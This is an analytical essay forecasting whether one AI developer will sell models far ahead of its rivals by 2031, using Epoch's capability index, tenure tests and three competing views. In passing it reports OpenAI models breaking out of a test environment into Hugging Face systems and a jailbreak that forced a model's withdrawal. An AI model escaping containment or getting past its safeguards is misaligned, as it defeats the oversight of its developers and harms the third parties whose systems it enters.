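# Will one AI lab release products well beyond the frontier within five years?

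## What counts as "well beyond the frontier"

Frontier AI developers, or frontier labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions and do long computer tasks on their own. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its DeepMind division. Since early 2023, the lead has moved among these three companies. Behind them are Meta (with its Muse models), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them.

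The frontier on a given date is the capability of the best model released by then. A developer's lead is the gap in capability between its own best released model and the best one released by any other developer. In late 2026, leads are small and brief. The question is whether they will stay that way until the end of 2031, or whether one company will sell something its rivals cannot come close to matching. Anthropic is the most discussed candidate.

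If "the frontier" means today's frontier, the claim is almost trivial, because nearly any lab still releasing models in 2031 will be well beyond it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score on its capability index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five more years at that rate would add 70 points. Even the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for the previous generation of models would add 30, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model of June 2024, and the best models of mid-2026. A lab a year behind its competitors in 2031 would still be selling models far more capable than any available now.

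The claim to forecast is that, at some point between December 2026 and the end of 2031, one developer's product will be far ahead of what rivals are selling on the same date. Testing this requires a rule for which models count, a measure of capability, and a threshold for how large the lead must be.

### From training to general release

A developer's staff usually use a new model before anyone outside the company does, and some models are never released. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the article, an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant for public release played the main part.

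After using a model internally, a lab may give it a restricted release, open only to selected and vetted customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds security flaws, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In a general release, any paying customer can use the model.

In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations in September 2026 and was due to give ChatGPT's paying subscribers access within days. Anthropic releases one underlying model under two names. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 lacks those blocks and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A general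 release can also be reversed. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026 because of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards).

For this forecast, a model counts only once it is generally released, whether it comes from the leader or a rival. The claim is about products, and a model that only ten vetted banks can use is barely a product. Outsiders also often cannot test a restricted model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A model released in stages therefore counts from the day ordinary paying customers get access.

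A model is also judged as it is sold, with its safeguards on. When the testing company Artificial Analysis tried Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the testers included those answers in the score. The score is therefore lower than the underlying model would get alone, but it is the right score for the product. A huge lead that existed only inside a company, or only among its vetted customers, would matter a great deal but would not count here.

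### The yardsticks

The main measure is the one behind the 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would mislead. Epoch instead estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty and steepness for every benchmark, all in one fit. In its simplest form the relation is a logistic curve:

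expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and good results on hard benchmarks raise C more than good results on easy ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

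Epoch acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that Epoch also uses each model's best result on each benchmark, so the score describes the model at its most expensive rather than in everyday use.

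The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps and a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as one from 85 to 100. That is a good reason not to say that one model is "twice as far ahead" as another. The objection is weaker against a lead measured in months, which depends only on how long the frontier takes to cover a given stretch of the scale.

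Anthropic keeps an in-house version of the index, also called "ECI", built largely on its own unpublished benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, scores from this version are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, so an "ECI" figure from an Anthropic document cannot establish whether Anthropic leads.

The other widely cited composite is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests. Version 4.0, from January 2026, gave equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...*, the version change alone lowered the top score from 73 to 50. Frequent revision keeps the tests hard but leaves no stable scale for converting points into months.

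Revising an index can also change which models appear to be ahead. On 3 September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-6 Astra of 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 and no better than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, after revising its index, Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol.

By mid-November the order had changed again. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 on version 5.0.1. Those scores are for each model's highest effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses before answering. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi observed that Fable 5.2's lead disappears one setting lower, with everyone tied at 62. The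 lead is thin because it depends on a setting few customers would choose.

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do unaided, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a developer 14 points ahead would be selling a model that can handle tasks about seven times as long as its best rival's model can. But once models complete most of the longest test tasks, the method gives little more than a lower bound, so it is poorly suited to measuring a large lead at the frontier.

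Tests of a single field produce the largest gaps. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). But on the ECI, Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version of that model.

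### From points to months

Dividing an ECI gap by 14 and multiplying by 12 converts it to months. The examples below, except the September one, use the scores Epoch AI published based on data from 1 September 2026.

| Gap in ECI points | Months of progress | A gap of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro, June 2026 |
| 2 | 1.7 | GPT-6 Astra (167) over the best rival (165), September 2026 |
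| 7 | 6 | Claude Fable 5 over Meta's best model, August 2026 |
| 14 | 12 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) over OpenAI's o3-pro (June 2025) |

The last row shows how large a 12-month lead is. In June 2026, a developer with that lead would have been selling Fable 5 while its rivals' best product was a model like o3-pro.

Small gaps between models are hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, runs from about 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress. The intervals at the top of the table are wider, at 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the two errors were independent, the difference between such a pair would be uncertain by about 4.4 points either way. (The models share many tests, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.) Astra's 2-point lead in September could therefore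 easily have been measurement error, while a 7-point gap would be larger than this margin of error.

Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new models and results. In an earlier edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1, a swing of 2.2 points, which is more than Astra's margin.

A lab could also gain a lead by chance. Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176 for the next frontier model. A single strong release could therefore land 6 points above the line without a break in the trend. If the nearest rival were exactly on the line, that would be close to a six-month lead. Chance is much less likely to produce a 14-point lead.

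The conversion rate between points and months depends on the pace of progress. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, a 7-point gap equaled 14 months; if progress doubled to 28 points a year, it would equal three. The thresholds are therefore in months, and their point equivalents change with the pace. It makes sense to measure that pace over the period before the leader's release, since including a breakaway release would steepen the trend and make the lead appear shorter in months.

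### The three tests

No agreed threshold exists for "well beyond", so the ones used here are a choice, and another author could defend different ones.

The gap criterion is met if, on some date in the window, one developer's best generally released model is ahead of every rival's by at least 6 months of progress (loose) or 12 months (strict). At the current rate of progress, those leads equal 7 and 14 ECI points. The loose threshold is just above measurement error. Most people hearing the claim would picture the strict version, a company selling products a year ahead of anyone else's.

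The **tenure** test requires that no rival release a better model for at least 12 months. The developer's own successor models do not stop the clock, because the test measures how long others need to catch up. The 12 months must fall inside the window, so the run has to begin by the end of 2030. This test needs no conversion rate. If rivals advance at the usual pace, a model 14 points ahead will also stay unsurpassed for about a year. But the two tests can give different results, because a modest lead would last if rivals stalled, and a large one would vanish within weeks if a rival had an equally good model nearly ready. Twelve months is long by recent standards. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, and the median stay since then has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven...*.

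**Breadth.** The model leads in software, in science or mathematics, and in office work at the same time, on scores produced by someone other than its developer. The claim comes true if the model passes this test and either the gap test or the tenure test.

The November 2026 releases show why breadth needs a separate test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's launch figures, in which Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 led by about four points on a coding benchmark, 69.9% to 65.5%, and trailed Gemini 4 Carbon on a benchmark of business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed more than double Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Both companies chose which results to highlight,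 and either could have named a field in which it was well beyond the frontier. But on the Artificial Analysis index, at full effort, their models were three points apart.

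## Three views on whether one lab will open a large lead

People who disagree about the next five years mostly agree that the best released models are now close together. One group expects the gaps to stay small because whatever one lab discovers soon reaches the others. A second thinks the labs are close only because humans still direct most of the research, and that one lab will take a large lead once AI systems take over the work. A third accepts that a lab could take such a lead but doubts that it would sell the model that put it ahead. Few writers hold any of these positions without qualification, and Anthropic has supplied arguments for all three at different times.

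### Leads stay short

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company that argued neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that protects a business from its competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author.

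Sernau was reacting to LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose parameters had leaked that March. Within weeks, volunteers were running it on laptops and adapting it for about $100 with low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small correction to the model and leaves the original unchanged. These corrections can be stacked, so many people's improvements accumulate, whereas a company that trains a new giant model from scratch starts without them. Sernau concluded that fast work on small models would win out over building larger ones in the long run. He also thought Google couldn't keep its work secret, because its researchers left for other companies so regularly that those companies probably knew everything Google knew.

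His boldest prediction, that open models would surpass OpenAI's unless the company changed course, has not come true. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with the memo, as did Patel and Ahmad when they published it. In autumn 2026 open models still trailed closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

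One of Sernau's own examples, a model called Vicuna, suggests why. A team from several universities had trained it for $300, and he listed it as roughly level with Google's Bard chatbot, though he doubted the test behind that result. The team had used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it requires somebody else to have built the stronger model first. It helps followers stay close to the leaders but is a poor way to overtake them. So Sernau was wrong about who would win, but he was closer to right in thinking that the leaders could keep little to themselves.

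Gilad Abiri, a law professor, makes a fuller case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing against governments that want to drop AI safety rules to outrun a rival country. He says their plan rests on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can create a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase. He is writing about the United States and China, but much of his reasoning applies more strongly to labs in the same country, which hire from the same pool of people and have no export controls between them.

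Part of the argument is that knowledge spreads between labs. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can stop an engineer from taking specific secrets to a new employer, but Abiri notes that they do not cover general skill or a sense of which methods work. Developers also publish research and release open-weight models, and some are hacked, as OpenAI was in 2023.

A follower also has the advantage of knowing what is possible. Abiri quotes Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who hold that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. The first lab to build something new has to pay for every approach that fails. Once its product is on sale, competitors know the result is achievable and roughly what it looks like, so they can drop other projects and work toward it.

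Abiri relies most on falling costs. Each level of capability becomes much cheaper to reach within a year or two, and he points to DeepSeek, which in January 2025 matched OpenAI's o1 model using export-restricted chips. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because falling costs explain why followers reach an old frontier quickly, but the leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the savings on moving further ahead.

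He also sets out the arguments for durable leads. Most are irrelevant to whether one American lab can stay ahead of another. One is that export controls keep the best chips from rivals, but American labs can all buy those chips. Another is that customers who have built a model into their systems find it expensive to switch. That protects a company's revenue, possibly for years after its model has stopped being the best, but it doesn't keep the model ahead.

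The remaining argument is that few companies can pay for the data centres that frontier models need. But for a lead to disappear, only one or two rivals need that much money. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's lead might be "fleeting" and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. That lead was mainly in business customers, but the $80 billion would also pay for computing power to train models.

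Anthropic has since given investors a similar warning in its own prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares. According to Yeni Şafak, it says that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. The same article reports a more telling figure, that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This means that the company has to win customers with new models about twice a year to keep its position.

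If leads stay short, competition at the end of 2031 will look like competition at the end of 2026, but with much more capable models. First place will change several times a year, the nearest rival will be a month or two behind, and an occasional lucky release will come close to the six-month threshold. It would seriously weaken this view if well-funded competitors spent a year trying to reproduce a result they knew to be possible and failed. One long lead would not refute it if the rivals had stopped trying, for example because of a court order or a chip shortage.

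### One lab breaks away

In a spring 2023 pitch to investors for $300 million, Anthropic said it expected the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also wrote that its planned models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" (AIwire 2023, citing TechCrunch).

The word "companies" is plural, so the sentence can describe a group of leaders that no one else can join as easily as a single winner. People still argue over whether "anyone" included OpenAI, given what Anthropic was telling others about its release plans. The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, and no company has pulled far ahead in the market. The group reading fits the evidence better so far, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still held the top three places in November 2026. But the pitch was about the cycles after 2026, which have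 hardly begun.

Leads have been easy to lose so far, but people who expect one to become impossible to close usually argue that the models will start doing the research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A company that could automate that labour might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The lab with the best model would then have the best researchers, who would build a better model, extending its lead. The study cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose median estimate for the full automation of his own job was 2029. That would leave two years before the end of 2031 for a gap to open.

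Anthropic has argued publicly that the field is heading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their successors without humans driving each step. In June 2026, it said that nobody had crossed this threshold yet but that it might come sooner than most institutions were ready for (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for its share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the business plan, and understands Anthropic to be saying that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

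That last claim supports the breakaway view less than it seems to, because a company that expects to lose unless it closes the loop must think its rivals can close it too. Similarly, Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. A lab that saw itself pulling far ahead of its rivals would have less need for that condition.

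Faster research does not by itself make a lead last, either. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one of them two months behind, and both speed up as they hand work to their models. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay produces a gap of a little over 2 points. If research became six times faster at both labs, the same delay would produce a gap of 14 points. Customers would see a huge difference between the two products, equal to a strict 12-month lead at the old pace. But the second lab would still match each model two months after its release, so the lead would fail the tenure test. Once the faster pace had become normal, a 14-point gap would count as only a two-month lead.

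For the delay itself to grow, the leader must have something that its rivals will lack when they reach the same stage. That might be a discovery that does not leak, but more often people point to money, which buys the computing power that automated researchers would need for their experiments. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on chips to build the next model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) applied this reasoning to the stock market, arguing that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centres and talent. OpenAI now plans to wait until 2027. According to thezvi's account of the S-1, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

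Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, after growing by 145 percent in the second. thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with those from OpenAI and others. So customers do respond to quality, as the breakaway argument requires, but they responded within a single quarter, and a company that leads for only a few months has little time to turn its revenue into an advantage in chips. Google, meanwhile, does not need to lead in AI to afford its next model, because it can pay for it with income from advertising and cloud computing.

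*AI 2027*, the best-known account of one lab breaking away, is a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an American company called OpenBrain, which builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. Each generation helps to build the next, and OpenBrain's American competitors fall steadily further behind. China's leading developer stays within months of it, but only because Chinese spies steal the parameters of one of OpenBrain's models. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain releases a smaller, cheaper version of its best system, which is unlike anything the public has seen, but it keeps the next, much stronger system for its own use.

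*AI 2027*, the most famous scenario in which one lab breaks away, still gives large roles to catch-up and secrecy. OpenBrain's product would probably pass the loose gap test, but the company's largest lead is in AI that no customer can buy, and China closes much of the gap through theft.

During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues came to expect coding to be automated some years later than in the story, but in April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier. If the breakaway came two or three years later than in the story, it would still happen before the end of 2031.

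People who expect one lab to break away think the pattern will change, so the short leads of 2023 to 2026 are not evidence against their view. The view is hard to test in advance because they can always say that the feedback loop has not closed yet. It can be tested once several labs hand most of their research to AI systems. If first place still changes hands every few weeks or months after that, the feedback is not producing the lead they predict. If they are right, leads will lengthen from one release to the next once the handover begins, and by 2031 one company's rivals will be selling roughly what it sold a year or more earlier.

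### The lead stays inside the company

A company can keep its best model off the market and still be too far ahead to catch. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this point in a 2024 online discussion of Anthropic's pitch, and described a market in which withholding the model would make commercial sense.

He suggested that frontier models might be a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few firms because entering it costs so much. Suppose two labs share the market and a newcomer considers spending $10 billion on a model to beat them. If it launches the model, the incumbents can cut their prices or release improvements they have been holding back. The newcomer then drops to third place, where customers have no reason to buy from it, and goes bankrupt. Investors can foresee this, so nobody funds the attempt, and the incumbents may never have to release those improvements.

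Gwern wondered whether this was Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical goods undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. Stix and colleagues repeat an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run. In a price war, a newcomer would cover the cost of each query but never recover what it spent on training.

His historical comparisons were Intel in processors, with AMD as its smaller rival, and Illumina in gene sequencing. He said both companies had large margins, and that competing with them was possible but very dangerous because they had many unreleased improvements they could bring out against anyone who became a threat. He offered Apple's and Google's phone operating systems as a different kind of stable pair. The cost of building a third system keeps others out, and margins on the software are low anyway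 because the owners make their money from devices and advertising.

In this account, the labs need to hold back only until they solve the safety problem, or until the models become so capable that further improvement is unnecessary or impossible. After that, the companies do whatever suits them.

The replies tested the idea from several sides:

- One person agreed that costly training and cheap use made such a market inevitable, but asked why it should hold two firms and not one. Perhaps, the same person suggested, large corporate customers would buy enough from the second supplier to keep it alive.
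- Another reply pointed out that Nvidia would much prefer to sell dozens of training clusters rather than two, and that governments have a reason to buy them, since no government can fully trust a model that someone else controls.
- A sceptic found it hard to believe that Anthropic had asked investors for billions while promising never to release a product much better than its main competitor's. Gwern answered that investors had put far more money into a start-up that told them to think of it "in the spirit of a donation", which was OpenAI's language.
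- Somebody else proposed a milder strategy, in which a lab gets far enough ahead to discourage entrants such as the French company Mistral while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind it.

The market in late 2026 fits only part of this view. Prices have fallen steeply, as they would in a price war. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. But newcomers are still competing. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, according to Vercel figures cited by Yeni Şafak.

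Gwern also explains less convincingly why two incumbents would hold back improvements from each other than why they would keep them in reserve against a third firm. If most of a lab's revenue comes from its newest models, each incumbent gains by releasing first, so the arrangement lasts only while both resist. Intel's advantage also came partly from factories that cost billions to copy, whereas a lab's reserve consists of a file of parameters and know-how that departing employees can take with them.

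Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. Their main reason is that if a model can do the work of a lab's own scientists, the lab may gain much more by using it than by selling access to it, especially if the lab's goal is artificial general intelligence. They also argue that any customer could be a competitor. A lab that keeps its best model off the market stops rivals from using it in their own research, and secrecy about its progress may stop them from speeding up.

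An outsider might be able to distinguish this account from Gwern's by how an incumbent responds to a challenger. Gwern's incumbents release something better, because the threat of doing so protects them. A lab that behaves as Stix and colleagues describe has no such reason to respond, so it would keep working and let a rival take first place in the public rankings.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence in April 2025 was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but made it available only in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues themselves attribute to caution. All of these models, or similar ones, eventually reached the public. If all labs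 wait six months, the gaps between their products stay the same. The clearest case of a company that intends to sell nothing along the way is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only announced product is a safe superintelligence.

Two later developments strengthen the argument somewhat. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, while internal use requires very little disclosure. A lab can therefore avoid some legal duties by keeping a model to itself. Anthropic also acknowledged in its S-1 that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab in that position has to release models it has not properly tested or let them accumulate unreleased, even if it wants to sell them all.

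On this view, the products on sale in 2031 would be close in capability, but one lab's private model would be far ahead. Outsiders would have to infer the lead from its effects, such as a run of scientific results that the company's public model could not reproduce. The view is hard to test because almost any pattern of close releases is compatible with a hidden lead. The best check would come from people who can see both the private and public models. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. If they found over several years that its internal models were only weeks ahead of its products, that would be strong evidence against this view. It would also be strong evidence against the view if a lab was a year ahead and kept releasing its best model as soon as it was ready.

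### Where the three views part

All three groups would expect released models to compete closely in 2026, so close competition doesn't show which group is right. They disagree about four things that model rankings don't measure.

| | Leads stay short | One lab breaks away | The lead stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from research automation | Speeds up all the labs at about the same time | Helps the leader most, and increasingly | Makes the best model worth more in-house than on sale |
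| Speed of catch-up | A few months | Slower than the leader's own progress | Too slow for newcomers, or unknown because rivals cannot see the target |
| Payoff of a lead | Brief, and the lab must keep earning it | Buys the computing power for the next model | Greater if the lab keeps something in reserve |
| Willingness to release | High, because rivals will release if the leader does not | High while sales pay for research | Low |

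Releasing a model helps competitors catch up faster, because they can study it, distil it and use it in their own work. A lab must therefore weigh the revenue from selling its best model against the part of its lead it would lose, and its choice depends on which it needs more.

Automating AI research affects whether a lab sells its best model as well as the size of its lead. If automation speeds up every lab equally, rivals remain as close in time as they are now. If it gives one lab the equivalent of millions of researchers, subscription revenue may seem small by comparison, and that lab has less reason to sell the model at all. A one-year lead in products on sale is most likely between these cases, when a lab is well ahead but still needs customers to pay for its computing power. Anthropic needs customers for now because it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers,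 which it owes whether or not its models stay ahead.

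## How large and how long leads have been since 2023

The most complete record of past leads comes from the ECI. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed every model that outscored all earlier models when it was released, and counted the days until the next such model came out. The count starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, because scores for earlier models are based on very little data.

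GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that new leaders now arrive sooner but improve on the previous one by less. All the leaders came from American companies, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

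In many of these changes, a company replaced its own model. In Epoch AI's scores from its September 2026 data, first place passed between companies only nine times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median time a company held first place was about 11 weeks, but OpenAI often held it much longer. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro led.

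The tenure test measures these company-level runs. OpenAI's longest run since GPT-4 began with o3 in April 2025 and ended 216 days later, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Two other OpenAI runs lasted about six months each. Rivals have sometimes needed half a year to retake first place, but never a full year.

### How reliable the record is

Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the measurement error. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, although the 90% interval for each model is more than six points wide. This left GPT-4's lead two weeks short of the 12-month tenure threshold. If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point lower, no rival would have passed GPT-4 until Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI acknowledges that counting only statistically significant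 changes would lengthen several leads.

Refits have also changed the order at the top. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, and ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the edition behind the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 had retaken the lead, by 162.5 to 161.7. Neither model had changed. OpenAI's run in first place from December 2025 therefore ended after six months in some editions and continued into the summer in another.

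Unreleased models are mostly missing from the record. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The July data list an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google system called AI Co-Mathematician, but include no score for either. The record therefore cannot show whether some lab already has a large private lead.

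The record also covers less than four years, and people, rather than AI systems, did most of the research for nearly all of that time. The only very long lead came at the start, when few companies were selling large language models.

### The largest leads

Epoch's count of days at the top measures how long a model led, but not by how much. Measuring the gap requires using the full list of scores to compare each new leader with the best model any other company had released by that date. The table gives the nine largest gaps up to June 2026, using the September data. Its last column counts the days until another company released a higher-scoring model, so the count for o1-mini continues past the release of OpenAI's own o1.

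| New leader | Best rival on that date | Lead in points | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 6 points a year | Days until a rival passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | LLaMA-65B (Meta) | 16.5 | 14 | 33 | 352 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 15 | 98 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6.6 | 5.7 | 13 | 130 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.8 | 5.0 | – | 47 |
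| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6 | 3.1 | – | 96 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.4 | 2.9 | – | 42 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.1 | 2.6 | – | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.8 | 2.4 | – | 23 |
| o3, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.4 | 2.1 | – | 216 |

The first three rows show the months at both the older and the newer pace of progress, because those models came out before or around the time the pace changed.

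GPT-4's 16.5-point lead is partly a result of how few models from early 2023 have scores. Its rival in the table, LLaMA-65B, was a model Meta offered to researchers, and the index leaves out everything released in 2022. The following months give a fairer picture. GPT-4's lead fell to 11.5 points in May 2023, when Google released PaLM 2, and to 6.7 in July, when Anthropic released Claude 2. Anthropic's Claude Instant cut it to 5.1 in August, and it stayed there for more than six months.

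At a pace of 6 points a year, a 12-month lead was only 6 points, so GPT-4 was above the strict gap threshold for almost five months. It is the only clear precedent for a company selling a product that rivals could not come close to matching. But most of the gap closed within five months, well before any rival passed GPT-4.

OpenAI set eight of the nine largest leads. Anthropic, the company people most often name as a candidate to break away, has none in the table. Its largest release-day lead up to June 2026 was 1.2 points, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o.

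### Why o1's large lead lasted only 14 weeks

OpenAI's o1 was its first full-sized reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 142.7 in December 2024. The last rival model to hold the record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0, so o1's lead can look like 12.7 points.

That figure is too high, because rivals had improved while o1-mini held first place. Google's updated Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.7 in September, and Anthropic's new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 in October. They don't appear in the list of leaders because they didn't beat o1-mini. Six days before o1 reached the top, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2, so o1's lead over its best rival was 7.5 points.

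It shrank quickly:

- On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7 and cut the lead to 2.9 points.
- On 24 February, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9.
- In late March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 by 2 points.

The length of a lead is roughly the gap divided by how fast rivals improve after the leader's release. At 14 points a year, rivals would have needed more than six months to close the 7.5-point gap. They closed it in 14 weeks because the best rival score was rising by about 30 points a year.

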